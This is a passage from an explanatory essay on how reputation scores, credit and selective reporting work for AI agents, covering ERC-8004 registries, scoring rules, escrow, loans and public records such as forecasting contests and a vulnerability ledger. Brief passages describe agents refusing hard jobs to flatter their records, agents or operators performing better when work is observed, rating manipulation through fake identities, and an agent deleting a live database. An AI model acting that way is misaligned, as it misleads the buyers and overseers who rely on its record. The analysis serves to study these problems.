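They advise against carrying reputations from one chain to another until each chain's ratings are reliable. At present, an agent's score on one chain is a poor predictor of its score on another. Among 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the correlation between the two scores was 0.05. The proposal *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* would link an agent's entries across chains. Its author has one agent on three chains, with a separate score on each. Nothing on the chains proves that the three scores belong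 to the same agent.

### Later counts and the missing registry

By 3 August 2026, the registries held 386,665 agents and 527,270 ratings on 26 networks, according to Jin and colleagues. BNB Smart Chain had 62% of the agents but 2% of the ratings, while Base had 10% of the agents and 79% of the ratings. Only 20,922 agents, about 5%, advertised a service through MCP, a common protocol for connecting AI models to tools.

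These totals do not measure growth since May. Jin and colleagues report fewer agents on Base and Ethereum than Xiong and colleagues did, and 11,705 ratings on BNB Smart Chain, where Xiong and colleagues reported 29,444. Reviewers can withdraw ratings but cannot erase them, so the two studies must have counted differently. Jin and colleagues took their totals from a public registry service, while Xiong and colleagues collected entries directly from the chains.

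The validation registry was still missing from the main networks in the spring. Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026), last updated on 26 April, lists it only on test networks and says a working group was still deciding how to handle certificates from trusted execution environments. Xiong and colleagues also found no live version on the three chains they studied. In June, the standard's official list of contracts gained an entry for another network, run by 0G Labs (2026), with only the identity and reputation registries.

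ERC-8004's main networks don't yet have a live validation registry, so they have no standard place to record an independent check of an agent's work, and buyers have to rely on the ratings. Outside developers have started to prepare for the registry. One contributor to Ethereum's discussion forum has written a contract that would send the results of a dispute process to both the validation and reputation registries.

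## Can a record be turned into a score that earns credit?

There are better ways to turn a history into a number than the easily manipulated average in ERC-8004's registries. A simple one needs only two counts. If an agent has done n jobs and s of them succeeded, its score is:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The Beta rule, named after the probability distribution behind it, adds 1 to an agent's successes and 2 to its total jobs, then divides the first by the second. The result is the chance that the next job succeeds, assuming every success rate was equally likely before the first job. A new agent scores 0.5, and one with 9 successes in 10 jobs scores 10/12, or 0.83. An agent with 90 successes in 100 jobs scores 91/102, or 0.89, because the longer record is stronger evidence of the same 90% success rate.

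That starting point suits a reader who knows nothing about the market. If most agents succeed 98% of the time, the reader could instead start each newcomer with 49 imaginary successes and one imaginary failure.

The rule treats all failures alike. An agent that completed 9,999 tasks and deleted a live database on the 10,000th would score 0.9998, so a buyer with a database to protect needs a separate score for destructive commands.

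### Old results and unequal raters

Operators change their agents, so many scoring rules give old results less weight. With a half-life of 30 days, a result counts half as much after 30 days and a quarter as much after 60. If an agent with 90 successes in 100 jobs does no more work, its record counts as 45 in 50 after one half-life, and its score falls from 0.89 to 0.88. After ten half-lives, the record has almost no weight and the score is 0.52.

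A scoring rule can also give more weight to raters who have a good record themselves, but a few of them can then outvote everyone else. *MiniRep* (2026) gives an example of a debate in which three malicious agents with high reputations give a wrong answer and seven honest agents give the right one. If each malicious agent has a weight of 0.9 and each honest one 0.3, the wrong answer wins by 2.7 to 2.1. An agent that does good work may also rate its competitors dishonestly.

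A third refinement is to limit each rater's influence, for example by counting only the average of the ratings that one account gives an agent. Repeated ratings from one account then carry no extra weight, though a person can still get around the limit by opening many accounts.

### Cairn

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a live service that agents can consult before they use a tool, a data source or another agent. Afterwards they can submit a rating between 0 and 1, with a written reason. A rating normally has full weight if the rater used the thing and half weight if the rater only inspected it.

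Cairn applies the Beta rule with a half-life of three days, then adjusts for how much evidence remains:

score = cμ + (1 − c)/2, where c = n/(n + 3)

Here μ is the Beta score and n is the total weight of the ratings after decay. Cairn reports c as its confidence in the score. This step pulls short records towards 0.5 a second time, so fresh records of 9 in 10 and 90 in 100 score 0.76 and 0.88 respectively. A single rating of zero lowers a newcomer's score only from 0.5 to 0.458.

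The formula limits the effect of each rating but not the total effect of one rater, so anyone who submitted 22 perfect ratings in quick succession could raise a newcomer's score above 0.9.

Chard and colleagues simulated markets in which some agents gave wrong answers or dishonest ratings, and averaged the results over 100 runs. When raters were honest, the scores of unreliable agents differed from their true success rates by 0.017 on average. Agents that worked well at first and then performed badly were caught in 95% of cases before the simulation ended. But customers then avoided these agents, their bad ratings faded, and they attracted new customers before being caught again.

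Dishonest raters did little harm while they were a minority. As slanderers approached half the population, nearly all honest agents looked bad. Colluding groups also escaped detection once they were no longer a minority. Where identities are nearly free, an attacker can acquire enough of them to form a majority. Chard and colleagues acknowledge that such Sybil attacks remain a fundamental threat.

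How well the simulated system detected lying agents also depended on how customers used the scores. Detection was measured with F1, which is 1 if the system catches every liar and accuses nobody else. F1 was 1.00 when customers chose agents at random and 0.94 when they favoured agents with higher scores. It fell to 0.07 when customers refused every agent below a threshold, because nobody was using the suspect agents and producing evidence about them. Similarly, a lender who rejects every applicant below a cut-off never learns which of them would have repaid.

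Cairn's search function is also worse at finding tools with mostly negative ratings. Chard and colleagues took tasks from Cairn's live records and checked whether a search would return the tool the agent had used. That tool was among the first five results 34% of the time if most of its ratings were negative, compared with 72% for other tools. An agent that relies on search could therefore miss important warnings.

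The researchers ran a test on real agents from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. An AI model rated three comments by each of the 5,000 most active commenters. About 73% of the agents averaged above 0.65, and 10% averaged below 0.35. These ratings had almost no correlation with the agents' "karma", Moltbook's measure of popularity. A second model re-rated 3,306 comments, and its ratings largely matched the first model's (correlation 0.85).

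The test shows that popularity is a poor guide to the quality of comments, at least as AI models judge it. It is weak evidence of whether an agent would do a paid job properly, because nobody hired the agents. Most of the low-rated agents were lazy or promoted themselves, and few were malicious. A single model supplied all the original ratings, so the test also did not involve a community of independent raters.

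### Limiting the money at risk

A buyer who trusts a score still has to decide how much money to risk on it. *AgentValve*, a payment system that Jianting Zhang, Zhongtang Luo and Aniket Kate proposed in October 2026, sets that limit through a network of trust.

Each participant trusts certain others up to a fixed sum. If A trusts C for 10 and C trusts a seller for 10, A can pay the seller up to 10 through C. The seller gets the money immediately, and the system reserves the trust along the path so that no other payment can use it. What happens next depends on the buyer's feedback:

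- After good feedback, the system frees the reserved trust, and the buyer also trusts the seller directly for the amount of the payment.
- After neutral feedback, or none by the deadline, the system only frees the reserved trust.
- After bad feedback, the system permanently removes the reserved trust from every link on the path.

Suppose two honest agents each trust a cheat for 10. The cheat creates four fake agents that trust one another for 1,000. Every payment from an honest buyer to any of them still has to cross one of the two links worth 10, so honest buyers can have at most 20 at risk at any moment. In general:

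money at risk ≤ total trust that honest agents extend to dishonest ones

In tests with 10,000 fake identities, the limit stayed the same. Under two simpler rules, which added up each seller's positive feedback or sales, the amount at risk grew 10,000-fold. The tests mainly confirm that the program behaves as expected from the proof.

Newcomers get their first trust from accounts that everyone assumes to be honest. A new seller pays a non-refundable fee and receives the same amount of trust, so a cheat who pays 10 and steals 10 gains nothing. But if the seller first does a job worth 10 for each of ten buyers and satisfies them all, they will trust it for another 100 in total. It could then take 110 in advance payments and deliver nothing.

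The limit also caps only what buyers can lose at any one time, not their total losses. If a buyer doesn't discover a fault before the feedback deadline, the reserved trust is freed by default and the seller can cheat again. In the example with a limit of 20, honest buyers would lose 60 over three such rounds. The limit gives little protection against a coding agent that leaves a security hole nobody notices for a year.

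Malicious buyers can also destroy trust between honest agents by leaving false complaints, but they must first pay honest sellers to gain any trust of their own. If paths can have at most H links, these buyers can destroy at most H − 1 units of trust for each unit they have paid.

The main practical obstacle is that few agents have dealt with each other yet. The network the researchers built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026 had 1,055 participants and 1,628 links. Even under the loosest settings, the system could authorise only half of 100 test payments, none larger than about $12. It authorised all of them on a dense artificial network of 8,192 participants, so the design may become more useful as the market grows. Authorising a payment between agents with a direct link costs 4 to 21 cents on Ethereum, which is too much for a typical x402 payment of about five cents,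 though a cheaper network would lower the cost.

### A good worker can be a bad borrower

A buyer who pays an agent in advance wants to know whether it will do the job. A lender also hands over money first, but it needs a borrower who will have the money when the loan is due and whom it can force to pay. Even an excellent coding agent may be unable to repay a loan because it may own nothing.

Suppose a lender expects a share p of its loans to default, and recovers a share q of the money it lent in those cases. Ignoring its other costs, it breaks even if it charges interest of:

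r = p(1 − q) / (1 − p)

If 10% of borrowers default and the lender recovers nothing from them, it must charge 11% interest to break even. If it recovers 80% of the principal, it can charge 2.2%. A performance history can help to estimate the default rate, but the recovery rate depends on collateral, courts and the borrower's other assets.

Charging a higher interest rate doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because a borrower who plans to disappear will accept any rate. *Consumer Credit without Collateral, Regulation or Intermediaries* describes a market for unsecured loans in which borrowers propose their own rates, and offering a very high rate reveals that a borrower is risky. A small group of sophisticated lenders picks out the better loans and leaves the rest to less experienced lenders.

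Cryptocurrency lenders have already tried to replace collateral with scores. Four Pillars, a research firm, says Spectral raised $30 million to assess borrowers from their blockchain records, then switched to building infrastructure for AI agents in 2024. It says Spectral switched because lenders on a blockchain could not force anyone to repay, did not know who the borrowers were, and could not link one person's several accounts. A borrower with a bad score could open a new account. According to DefiLlama's *The Return of Uncollateralised Lending in Crypto*, the three largest services for unsecured loans had $134 million outstanding, compared with $19.8 billion at leading services that require collateral.

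### Reputation as collateral

Xu proposes that agents without assets stake their reputation instead. A score would summarise an agent's past work and fall if the agent defaulted.

Such a penalty may deter default, but it does not compensate the lender, who cannot sell a ruined reputation the way they could sell a repossessed car. An operator that would lose 40 by starting again under a new name, as in the earlier example, still gains by defaulting on any debt above 40. Three lenders who don't know of each other might each lend 30 against the same reputation, and the operator would then gain by defaulting on the combined debt of 90.

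An operator might also buy the reputation, or manufacture it. Digital Bytes' *AI agents now have on-chain credit scores* warns that someone could build up an agent's score and sell the identity to a borrower who wants to pass a credit check. It cites an agent, Kai Gritun, that submitted 103 code changes to 95 software projects within days of its profile's creation. *AgentCity* (2026) proposes a system in which nobody can buy, trade or transfer reputation, and earning money does not raise it. An operator could still secretly give the agent's key to someone else.

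### Escrow, collateral and loans to the operator

Escrow reduces the need for credit. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft Ethereum standard, describes a contract in which the client deposits the full payment before work starts. The agent submits its work, and an evaluator named in the contract either approves it, which releases the payment, or rejects it. If the job expires, the client gets a refund.

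The agent no longer has to trust the client to pay, and the client no longer pays for work that never arrives, but both have to trust the evaluator. A contributor to the forum discussion of *ERC-8183* pointed out that an agent's operator who secretly controls the evaluator can approve worthless work and take the payment, and the record will look normal. An evaluator who sides with the client can reject good work. Four Pillars notes that the standard has no appeal procedure of its own and recommends reputation systems or stakes for valuable jobs. But an evaluator's reputation can be manipulated in the same ways as an agent's.

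Escrow also doesn't give the agent money to work with. If a job pays 100 but the agent must first spend 20 on computing, somebody has to advance the 20.

A lender with enough collateral doesn't need a score. On most blockchain lending services, a borrower must deposit assets worth more than the loan, and the service sells them if their value falls too far. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) explains that a borrowing agent must therefore keep watching prices and be ready to add collateral or repay early. This arrangement suits an agent that has assets and wants cash without selling them, but an agent with no assets can't borrow this way.

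The simplest alternative is to lend to the operator. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) disputes the assumption that agents need their own money. A company can borrow in its own name and let its agent spend within limits. Ant International has introduced a business account for this purpose, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026).

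| Arrangement | What protects whoever pays first | What a performance history adds | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan against reputation | The operator's fear of losing future work | The main evidence for the decision | The lender recovers nothing |
| Loan against collateral | Assets the lender can sell | Very little | The assets lose value before the lender can sell them |
| Escrow | A refund if the evaluator rejects the work | Help in choosing an agent and an evaluator | The evaluator colludes with one side |
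| Loan to the operator | A legal claim on the operator | Evidence of what the agent is likely to earn | The operator is insolvent or hard to sue |

A lender could also combine escrow with a loan. It would pay the 20 directly to the computing supplier, and the contract would repay the lender first when the evaluator approved the work. The agent could not take the money, so the main risk would be that it failed at the job. A performance history measures that risk, so for loans of this kind a good record of work is also good evidence of creditworthiness. If the agent succeeded at 90% of similar jobs, the lender would break even at 11% interest.

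### Loans to agents so far

*Why Agents Shouldn't Borrow Money* (George, 2026), a blog post by an AI agent, proposes a similar arrangement. The agent wrote it after failing to borrow from Clawloan, a service that held $71 in deposits and had never made a loan.

In April 2026, Bank of Bots announced what it called the world's first loan to an AI agent. According to FF News' *Bank of Bots Emerges from Stealth to Launch the First Financial Infrastructure* (2026), the agent applied for the loan, signed the agreement with its own key and received the money in its own account. But the agent's human operator had to pass an identity check, and the lender based its decision only partly on the agent's blockchain activity. The announcement omits the size of the loan and whether the operator must repay it if the agent doesn't.

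Bank of Bots calculates its credit score from an agent's payment volume, variety of trading partners, account age and repayment history. An operator could inflate the first two by paying its own accounts. Bank of Bots also asks agents to submit their own payment proofs, so they could omit unflattering ones.

Other projects are still demonstrations. ETHGlobal's *MeritScore* describes a hackathon entry that decides which agents may borrow on a test network. The system approved a disciplined trading agent with an 11% return, rejected a volatile one with a 28% return, and gave a third, which showed evidence of sham trades, a score of zero.

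Lenders do not appear to have published default rates for loans to agents. Until they do, nobody can check whether agents with high credit scores repay more often than agents with low ones.

### What credit bureaus can teach

Lenders to people and firms have shared repayment records for much longer. *Information Sharing, Lending and Defaults* (Jappelli and Pagano, 2002) compared countries and found that banks lent more, and faced lower credit risk, where lenders shared information. Other differences between those countries could explain the result, but a causal link is plausible because sharing helps lenders avoid bad risks, and borrowers know that defaulting on one lender will hurt their standing with all the others.

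Sharing more information about borrowers can discipline them less. *Sharing Default Information as a Borrower Discipline Device* (Padilla and Pagano, 2000) shows this with a model in which lenders share either past defaults alone or everything they know. If they share only defaults, a sound borrower who defaults looks like a bad one, and so works hard to avoid defaulting. If they also share evidence that the borrower is sound, a default does less damage to the borrower's standing, so the borrower has less reason to avoid it.

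The same could happen with agents. If a public history included every trace, readers might see that a failure was a fluke and forgive it, and the operator would then have less reason to spend money on testing. But buyers also need the details to judge whether the failure could happen to them, and engineers need them to fix it. So the argument for sharing less is stronger for a register of unpaid debts than for a record of how an agent works.

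A credit bureau depends on borrowers who cannot easily change their identity, so a bureau for agents would need to record the operator's debts. It would also need to be much faster than a bureau for people, because software can apply to fifty lenders in a minute. AgentValve prevents the equivalent problem with payments by reserving trust the moment a buyer uses it. A shared loan register could reserve part of an operator's credit limit in the same way, provided every lender used it.

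### When should a bad mark expire?

Many countries require credit bureaus to delete old defaults. *Bankruptcy: Is It Enough to Forgive or Must We Also Forget?* (Elul and Gottardi, 2015) models the effect of this on borrowers. Borrowers who know that lenders will forget a default have less reason to avoid one. But a borrower who has already defaulted has little reputation left to protect, and forgetting restores the incentive to make an effort. If borrowers are patient enough and low effort is not too wasteful, the best law requires some forgetting, which lenders would not choose on their own.

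Deleting records has done harm in practice. *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?* (Musto, 2004) studied Americans whose bankruptcies disappeared from their credit reports after ten years. Their scores and credit limits rose substantially at first, but they later defaulted more often than their full records would have predicted. In 2012, Chile made its credit bureaus stop reporting defaults for 2.8 million people. *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* (Liberman, Neilson and colleagues, 2018) found that defaulters could borrow more afterwards, but that lenders could no longer distinguish them from similar people who had always repaid. The people who had always repaid borrowed less, and total borrowing fell by 3.5%.

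The reasons for forgetting people's defaults only partly apply to software. A person's circumstances can improve with time, but an unchanged program may repeat the same mistake years later. Its failures should lose weight only after the operator changes the model, instructions or tools and tests show that the change fixed the problem. Gradual decay makes more sense for services that change without notice, which are what Cairn was designed for. Cairn's three-day half-life would be far too short for debts, because a default would have less than a thousandth of its original weight after 30 days.

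An operator's unpaid debts should stay on record longer than the mistakes of an old agent version, because the same people may still be in charge. But if the operator can start again under a new name, a bad mark works only while living with it is easier than building a new reputation. A penalty that lasts beyond that point mostly punishes operators who keep their names.

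## Can a truthful record mislead by what it leaves out?

A lender who checks an agent's score sees only the agent the operator chose to show. Suppose an operator registers 1,024 agents, and each guesses at random whether a price will rise or fall. About 512 are right in the first round, about 256 are right in the first two, and about one is right in the first ten. The operator advertises that one and abandons the rest.

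An operator with 1,024 accounts can guarantee that one of them guesses correctly ten times in a row. In each round, half of the accounts that have been right so far say "up" and half say "down", which leaves exactly one perfect record. That record is authentic, because the agent signed every guess and published its hash before the deadline, but the agent's next guess still has only a 50% chance of being right.

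An operator can run many agents and present only the winner's record. Signatures and timestamps don't expose this, because nobody altered or backdated anything. To judge the record, the reader needs to know how many agents started. A single agent guessing at random would get ten yes-or-no predictions right only 1 time in 1,024, so if the operator ran just one, its perfect record is good evidence of skill. If the operator ran 1,024, we would expect one perfect record by luck alone. The reader can learn the number only if the operator registered all the agents before the first round, under a name that connects them. The 1,023 losers may be in the same public registry as the winner, but if they have separate keys, they look like other people's agents.

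Fund companies have similarly started several funds privately and, after a trial period, opened some of them to the public. In *Mutual Fund Incubation* (2010), the economist Richard Evans found that funds in their private period outperformed other funds by 3.5%, adjusted for risk, but that this advantage disappeared after the funds opened to the public.

The same thing can happen without any intent to deceive, because people talk about winners. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* repeats and accepts a founder's claim that an AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. If the AI did this by doubling its money about sixteen times in double-or-nothing bets at even odds, luck alone would produce the result in about one of every 65,000 accounts. Luck would be a much less likely explanation if the AI had made thousands of small bets. To judge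 whether the AI was skilled or lucky, a reader would need to know how many bets it made and how many other people had tried.

### Why silence should count as bad news

Economists have argued that selective reporting (publishing the flattering part of a record and withholding the rest) should be self-defeating. Sanford Grossman made this argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), as did Paul Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

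Suppose each operator's record is worth a whole number from 1 to 5, all equally likely. Operators can prove their number for free but cannot lie about it, and buyers pay what they expect the record to be worth. If everyone stayed silent, buyers would expect a 3, so operators with a 4 or 5 would publish. The silent operators would then have an average of 2, so those with a 3 would publish. That would leave an average of 1.5, so those with a 2 would publish. Only operators with a 1 would then have nothing to gain by publishing, so buyers would infer that any silent operator has a 1.

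This unravelling would make it unnecessary to require public histories for agents, but it depends on buyers knowing that every operator has a record. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) examined what happens when some people have no evidence to show and outsiders can't tell which ones.

Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a share q of operators have a record that proves theirs. An operator with a record publishes it only if its quality is above the average that buyers expect from silent operators. This gives a cut-off of:

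t = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q))

If three quarters of operators have a record, the cut-off is 1/3. The silent group then consists of the quarter with no record, whose average quality is 1/2, and another quarter who hide a bad one, whose average is 1/6. The silent group's overall average is 1/3, which matches the cut-off. Even if 99% of operators had a record, those with the worst 9% of records would stay silent.

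New agents have no history, so an operator with a bad record can explain a missing one by claiming to be new. A public list of every operator's agents and their start dates would remove this excuse, even if it contained no results.

Buyers may also be too trusting. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin had pairs of volunteers play a game much like the example above. One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to the other, who then guessed it. The first player earned more when the guess was higher, and the second earned more when it was more accurate. The first players usually showed high numbers and hid low ones, and the second players guessed too high when the number was hidden. The mistake shrank when players learned the hidden number after each round, but a buyer who never hires a silent operator doesn't get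 that feedback.

The same mistake seems to occur outside the laboratory. *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012), by Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo, examined 1,303 films and found that studios earned 10% to 30% more at the US box office when they did not show a film to critics before its release. These films tended to disappoint audiences.

### How much voluntary records exaggerate

Hedge funds choose whether to report their returns to commercial databases, which creates two biases. Survivorship bias arises when a database drops closed funds, which usually did badly. Backfill bias arises when a fund joins after a good run and adds its earlier returns. William Fung and David Hsieh, in *Performance Characteristics of Hedge Funds and Commodity Funds* (2000), estimated that survivorship raised average reported returns by 3 percentage points a year and backfilling by another 1.4.

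Vikas Agarwal, Vyacheslav Fos and Wei Jiang later used the funds' compulsory shareholding filings to study those that did not report to the databases. Their *Inferring Reporting-Related Biases in Hedge Fund Databases* (2013) found that funds tended to start reporting after unusually good returns, which did not last, and that returns worsened after funds stopped reporting. But the overall difference in performance between reporting and non-reporting funds was not significant on every measure. A fund's absence from the databases does not always mean it did badly, because some successful funds stay out when they don't need new investors.

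A registry of agents would have survivorship bias if it hid abandoned agents, and backfill bias if it let operators upload results from before their agents joined. It could avoid both by keeping abandoned agents in its averages and excluding those earlier results.

Medicine has better evidence, because regulators see trial results that journals do not publish. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Erick Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared 74 trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with their published versions. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of these. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, 11 were published as if positive, and 3 were published as negative. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, although the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive.

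Registering trials in advance makes such omissions visible. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin studied large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015). Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials (57%) reported a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register trials and declare their main outcome beforehand, only 2 of 25 (8%) did. This is a before-and-after comparison of 55 trials, so better standard treatment could also have made new benefits harder to find, though it would have to account for a drop this large.

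Registration works only if someone compares the results with the plan. In *COMPare* (2019), Ben Goldacre and colleagues did this for 67 trials in leading medical journals and found 58 with discrepancies serious enough to need a correction letter. Some researchers had left out outcomes they had promised to report, and some had added new ones without saying so.

### Flattering choices within one record

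A single agent's record can also mislead when it contains every job the agent did. An operator can accept only easy jobs. In this invented example, agent B is better at both kinds of work but has a much lower overall score:

| | Easy jobs | Hard jobs | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 882 of 900 (98%) | 70 of 100 (70%) | 952 of 1,000 (95%) |
| Agent B | 99 of 100 (99%) | 720 of 900 (80%) | 819 of 1,000 (82%) |

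David Dranove and colleagues, in *Is More Information Better?* (2003), found that after New York and Pennsylvania published the death rates of heart surgeons' patients, surgeons and hospitals shifted towards healthier patients, and outcomes for sicker patients got worse. An AI agent could similarly improve its record by refusing difficult jobs. Readers can compare agents on jobs of equal difficulty if someone other than the operator rates the difficulty before the work starts. They would also want to see the jobs each agent refused.

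An operator can choose when a record starts and stops. In October 2025 the research lab Nof1 began a contest called Alpha Arena, in which AI models traded cryptocurrency with real money for 17 days. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) reports that the market turned on about 22 October, four days in, and most of the models went from profit to loss. A record that stopped on 21 October would have accurately shown most of them in profit and left out the losses that followed.

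The choice of comparison group matters as much. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot came 37th of 551 entrants in a 2025 contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, which put it in the top 7%. But many entrants answered only a few questions, and the bot also came 37th among the 51 who answered more than three quarters of the questions.

A forecaster could likewise beat the average member of the public and still add no information beyond the market price. *The copier line* examined 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison of human and AI forecasts. Of these, 442 scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it. Even if all 527 were exactly as accurate as the price, about 26 would pass a test of skill at the 5% significance level by luck.

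Finally, an agent may behave better when its work counts towards the record. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to cut their emissions when they detected an official test. US regulators announced in 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides on the road. An operator could similarly use an expensive model for public jobs and a cheap one for private customers. This would be harder if an outsider waited until the agent had finished all its jobs and then randomly chose which ones to examine.

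### Anthropic's ledger of software flaws

Anthropic's public ledger of software flaws shows how much a verifiable record can leave open to interpretation. In April 2026 the company started Project Glasswing, in which it and its partners use Claude models to search for flaws in important software. Anthropic reports the flaws it finds in open-source software to the people who maintain the code. The ledger contains a hash of the details of each flaw that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Anthropic can therefore keep a flaw secret until its disclosure window closes and then show that it hasn't rewritten the description.

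According to Anthropic (2026), its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws, including many that nobody had checked, and maintainers had released fixes for 629.

The ledger has 7,349 entries. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a breakdown by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, who counted 217 entries marked fixed, 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, and 193 that it had not yet reported. The rest were 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings.

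These counts support very different success rates:

| What the rate measures | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed findings that the firms confirmed | 6,009 of 6,376 | 94.2% |
| Reported flaws that maintainers have fixed, by Anthropic's total | 629 of 5,087 | 12.4% |
| Reported flaws that the ledger marks fixed | 217 of 5,083 | 4.3% |
| All candidates that the ledger marks fixed | 217 of 37,966 | 0.6% |

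VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the two numbers in the last row and calls the result "a staggering failure". But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone checked it. Most candidates have never reached a maintainer, so nobody could have fixed them in response to a report. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) attributes this to a shortage of people to check the findings.

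The 94.2% rate, by contrast, makes the results look better than they are. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that it covers only about 17% of the candidates and gives no information about the rest. Anthropic gives priority to flaws that look severe, so the firms probably did not review a random sample. The rate also counts real bugs that someone had already reported or that maintainers don't intend to fix.

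Maintainers' judgments are less favourable. By November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports and decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and 6 were of low severity. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) looks at findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high in severity, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

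VulnCheck's choices also made Anthropic look worse. It reported that Anthropic had added only 15 fixes since September, because the number marked fixed in the ledger rose from 202 to 217. Anthropic's total of fixed flaws rose from 421 to 629 over about the same period. VulnCheck also inferred from the jump in duplicates that other people were finding the flaws first, but Anthropic uses that label when two of its own findings turn out to be the same bug. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and Cornelißen, who disputes some of its conclusions, runs a competing AI service for finding flaws.

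The ledger may also understate what the project has achieved. Cornelißen notes that it leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products.

The hashes settle few of these disputes. About 30,600 candidates have no entry, so the ledger does not commit Anthropic to a full list of the candidates its models flagged. The commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date it computed the hash, so an outsider who wants a reliable date needs a saved copy of the ledger. Anthropic does promise never to remove a hash, and it disclosed that three of its totals fell in November because it had stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings.

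In June 2026, Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it. Anthropic could answer part of this objection without revealing any flaws. It could publish a hash of every candidate flaw before review and have an outsider pick 400 at random for the security firms to check. The share of those that proved real would estimate the share among all candidates to within about five percentage points.

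### Contests that fix the list first

In a contest, the organiser can choose the entrants, the tasks and the scoring rule before anyone knows the results. Metaculus ran one from January to April 2026 in which 173 bots answered 297 forecasting questions. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of those questions, and Metaculus hid their answers from the bots.

Metaculus entered 62 of the bots itself, so it could have publicized only the best results. In five earlier contests, its best bots finished 4th, 6th, 1st, 2nd and 10th. Those placings would look impressive alone, but readers can see the full list of entrants, and none of Metaculus's bots made the top ten in spring 2026.

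To compare bots with people, Metaculus picked the ten bots that did best on the questions only bots had answered, and combined their forecasts on the other 99 questions. A bot that had reached the top ten by luck would have no advantage on those. A second test like this would also reveal that the winner among the 1,024 guessers had only been lucky.

The contest ranks entrants by their total score, which discourages them from answering only the questions that suit them. On the 99 shared questions, a bot called Preseen-Chestnut had the fifth-best average of any person or bot, but it answered only 71 of them and came fifteenth. It may have missed the other 28 through bad luck, but if the ranking had used averages, it could easily have hidden weak results by skipping questions.

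In the spring contest, the professionals beat the team of bots by an average of 1.25 points per question. The 95% confidence interval ran from a lead of 4.87 points for the professionals to a lead of 2.37 for the bots. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. So a supporter of either side could choose a true figure that favored that side.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that in the next contest, which had 274 bots, the professionals led by only 0.26 points. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 93.5% of the time. A contest of this size cannot detect a small difference, so the result doesn't prove that they are equally good. In the spring, the margin of error was about 3.6 points on 99 questions, and reducing it to one point would take about 1,300 questions.

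The evidence that bots have improved is stronger. In the second quarter of 2025 they trailed by 20 points, with an interval from 11 to 29, which does not overlap the spring 2026 interval. The questions and the professionals may have differed between the two periods, but the change is too large to be explained by luck on individual questions.

Alpha Arena also fixed its entrants in advance. Six models each received $10,000, the same market data and the same instructions, and anyone can check their trades on a blockchain. Qwen3-Max gained 22% and DeepSeek v3.1 gained 5%. The other four lost between 31% and 63%, and the six lost 28% on average. Without the full list of results, Qwen's operator could have advertised the gain as proof that AI can trade.

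The contest is weak evidence about which model is best. Each model traded once, for 17 days, in a single market, with enough borrowed money to magnify the effects of luck and skill. Qwen made only 43 trades. All six models also faced the same turn in prices, so their results are not six independent tests of whether AI can trade.

In a second season in late 2025, eight models traded tokens linked to US technology shares under four sets of rules. Only 6 of the 32 results were profitable, and the models together lost about a third of their money. The best model, Grok 4.20, gained 35% under one set of rules but 12% across all four. Sina also reports that the median model made money in only 2 of 11 similar contests. That figure is more useful to an investor than the name of any winner, although it covers only the contests that somebody tracked.

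### Registering an agent's work in advance

An operator could register an agent's work the way researchers register a trial. Before the agent starts, the operator would publish and anchor a signed statement listing all the agents it is running for the purpose, the jobs that will count, the test for success, and the record's start and end dates.

Escrow contracts such as ERC-8183 could do part of this automatically, because the client's deposit shows that a job exists before anyone knows how it will turn out. The operator could still do risky jobs outside the contract or through an account that nobody links to the operator. A register of agents therefore needs some way to identify operators, or they could use multiple registrations to mislead people just as they could use multiple accounts.

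Operators might also register work and never report the results. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found this problem in medicine. Of 4,209 trials that US law required to report results, 41% did so within the one-year deadline and 64% by the time of the study.

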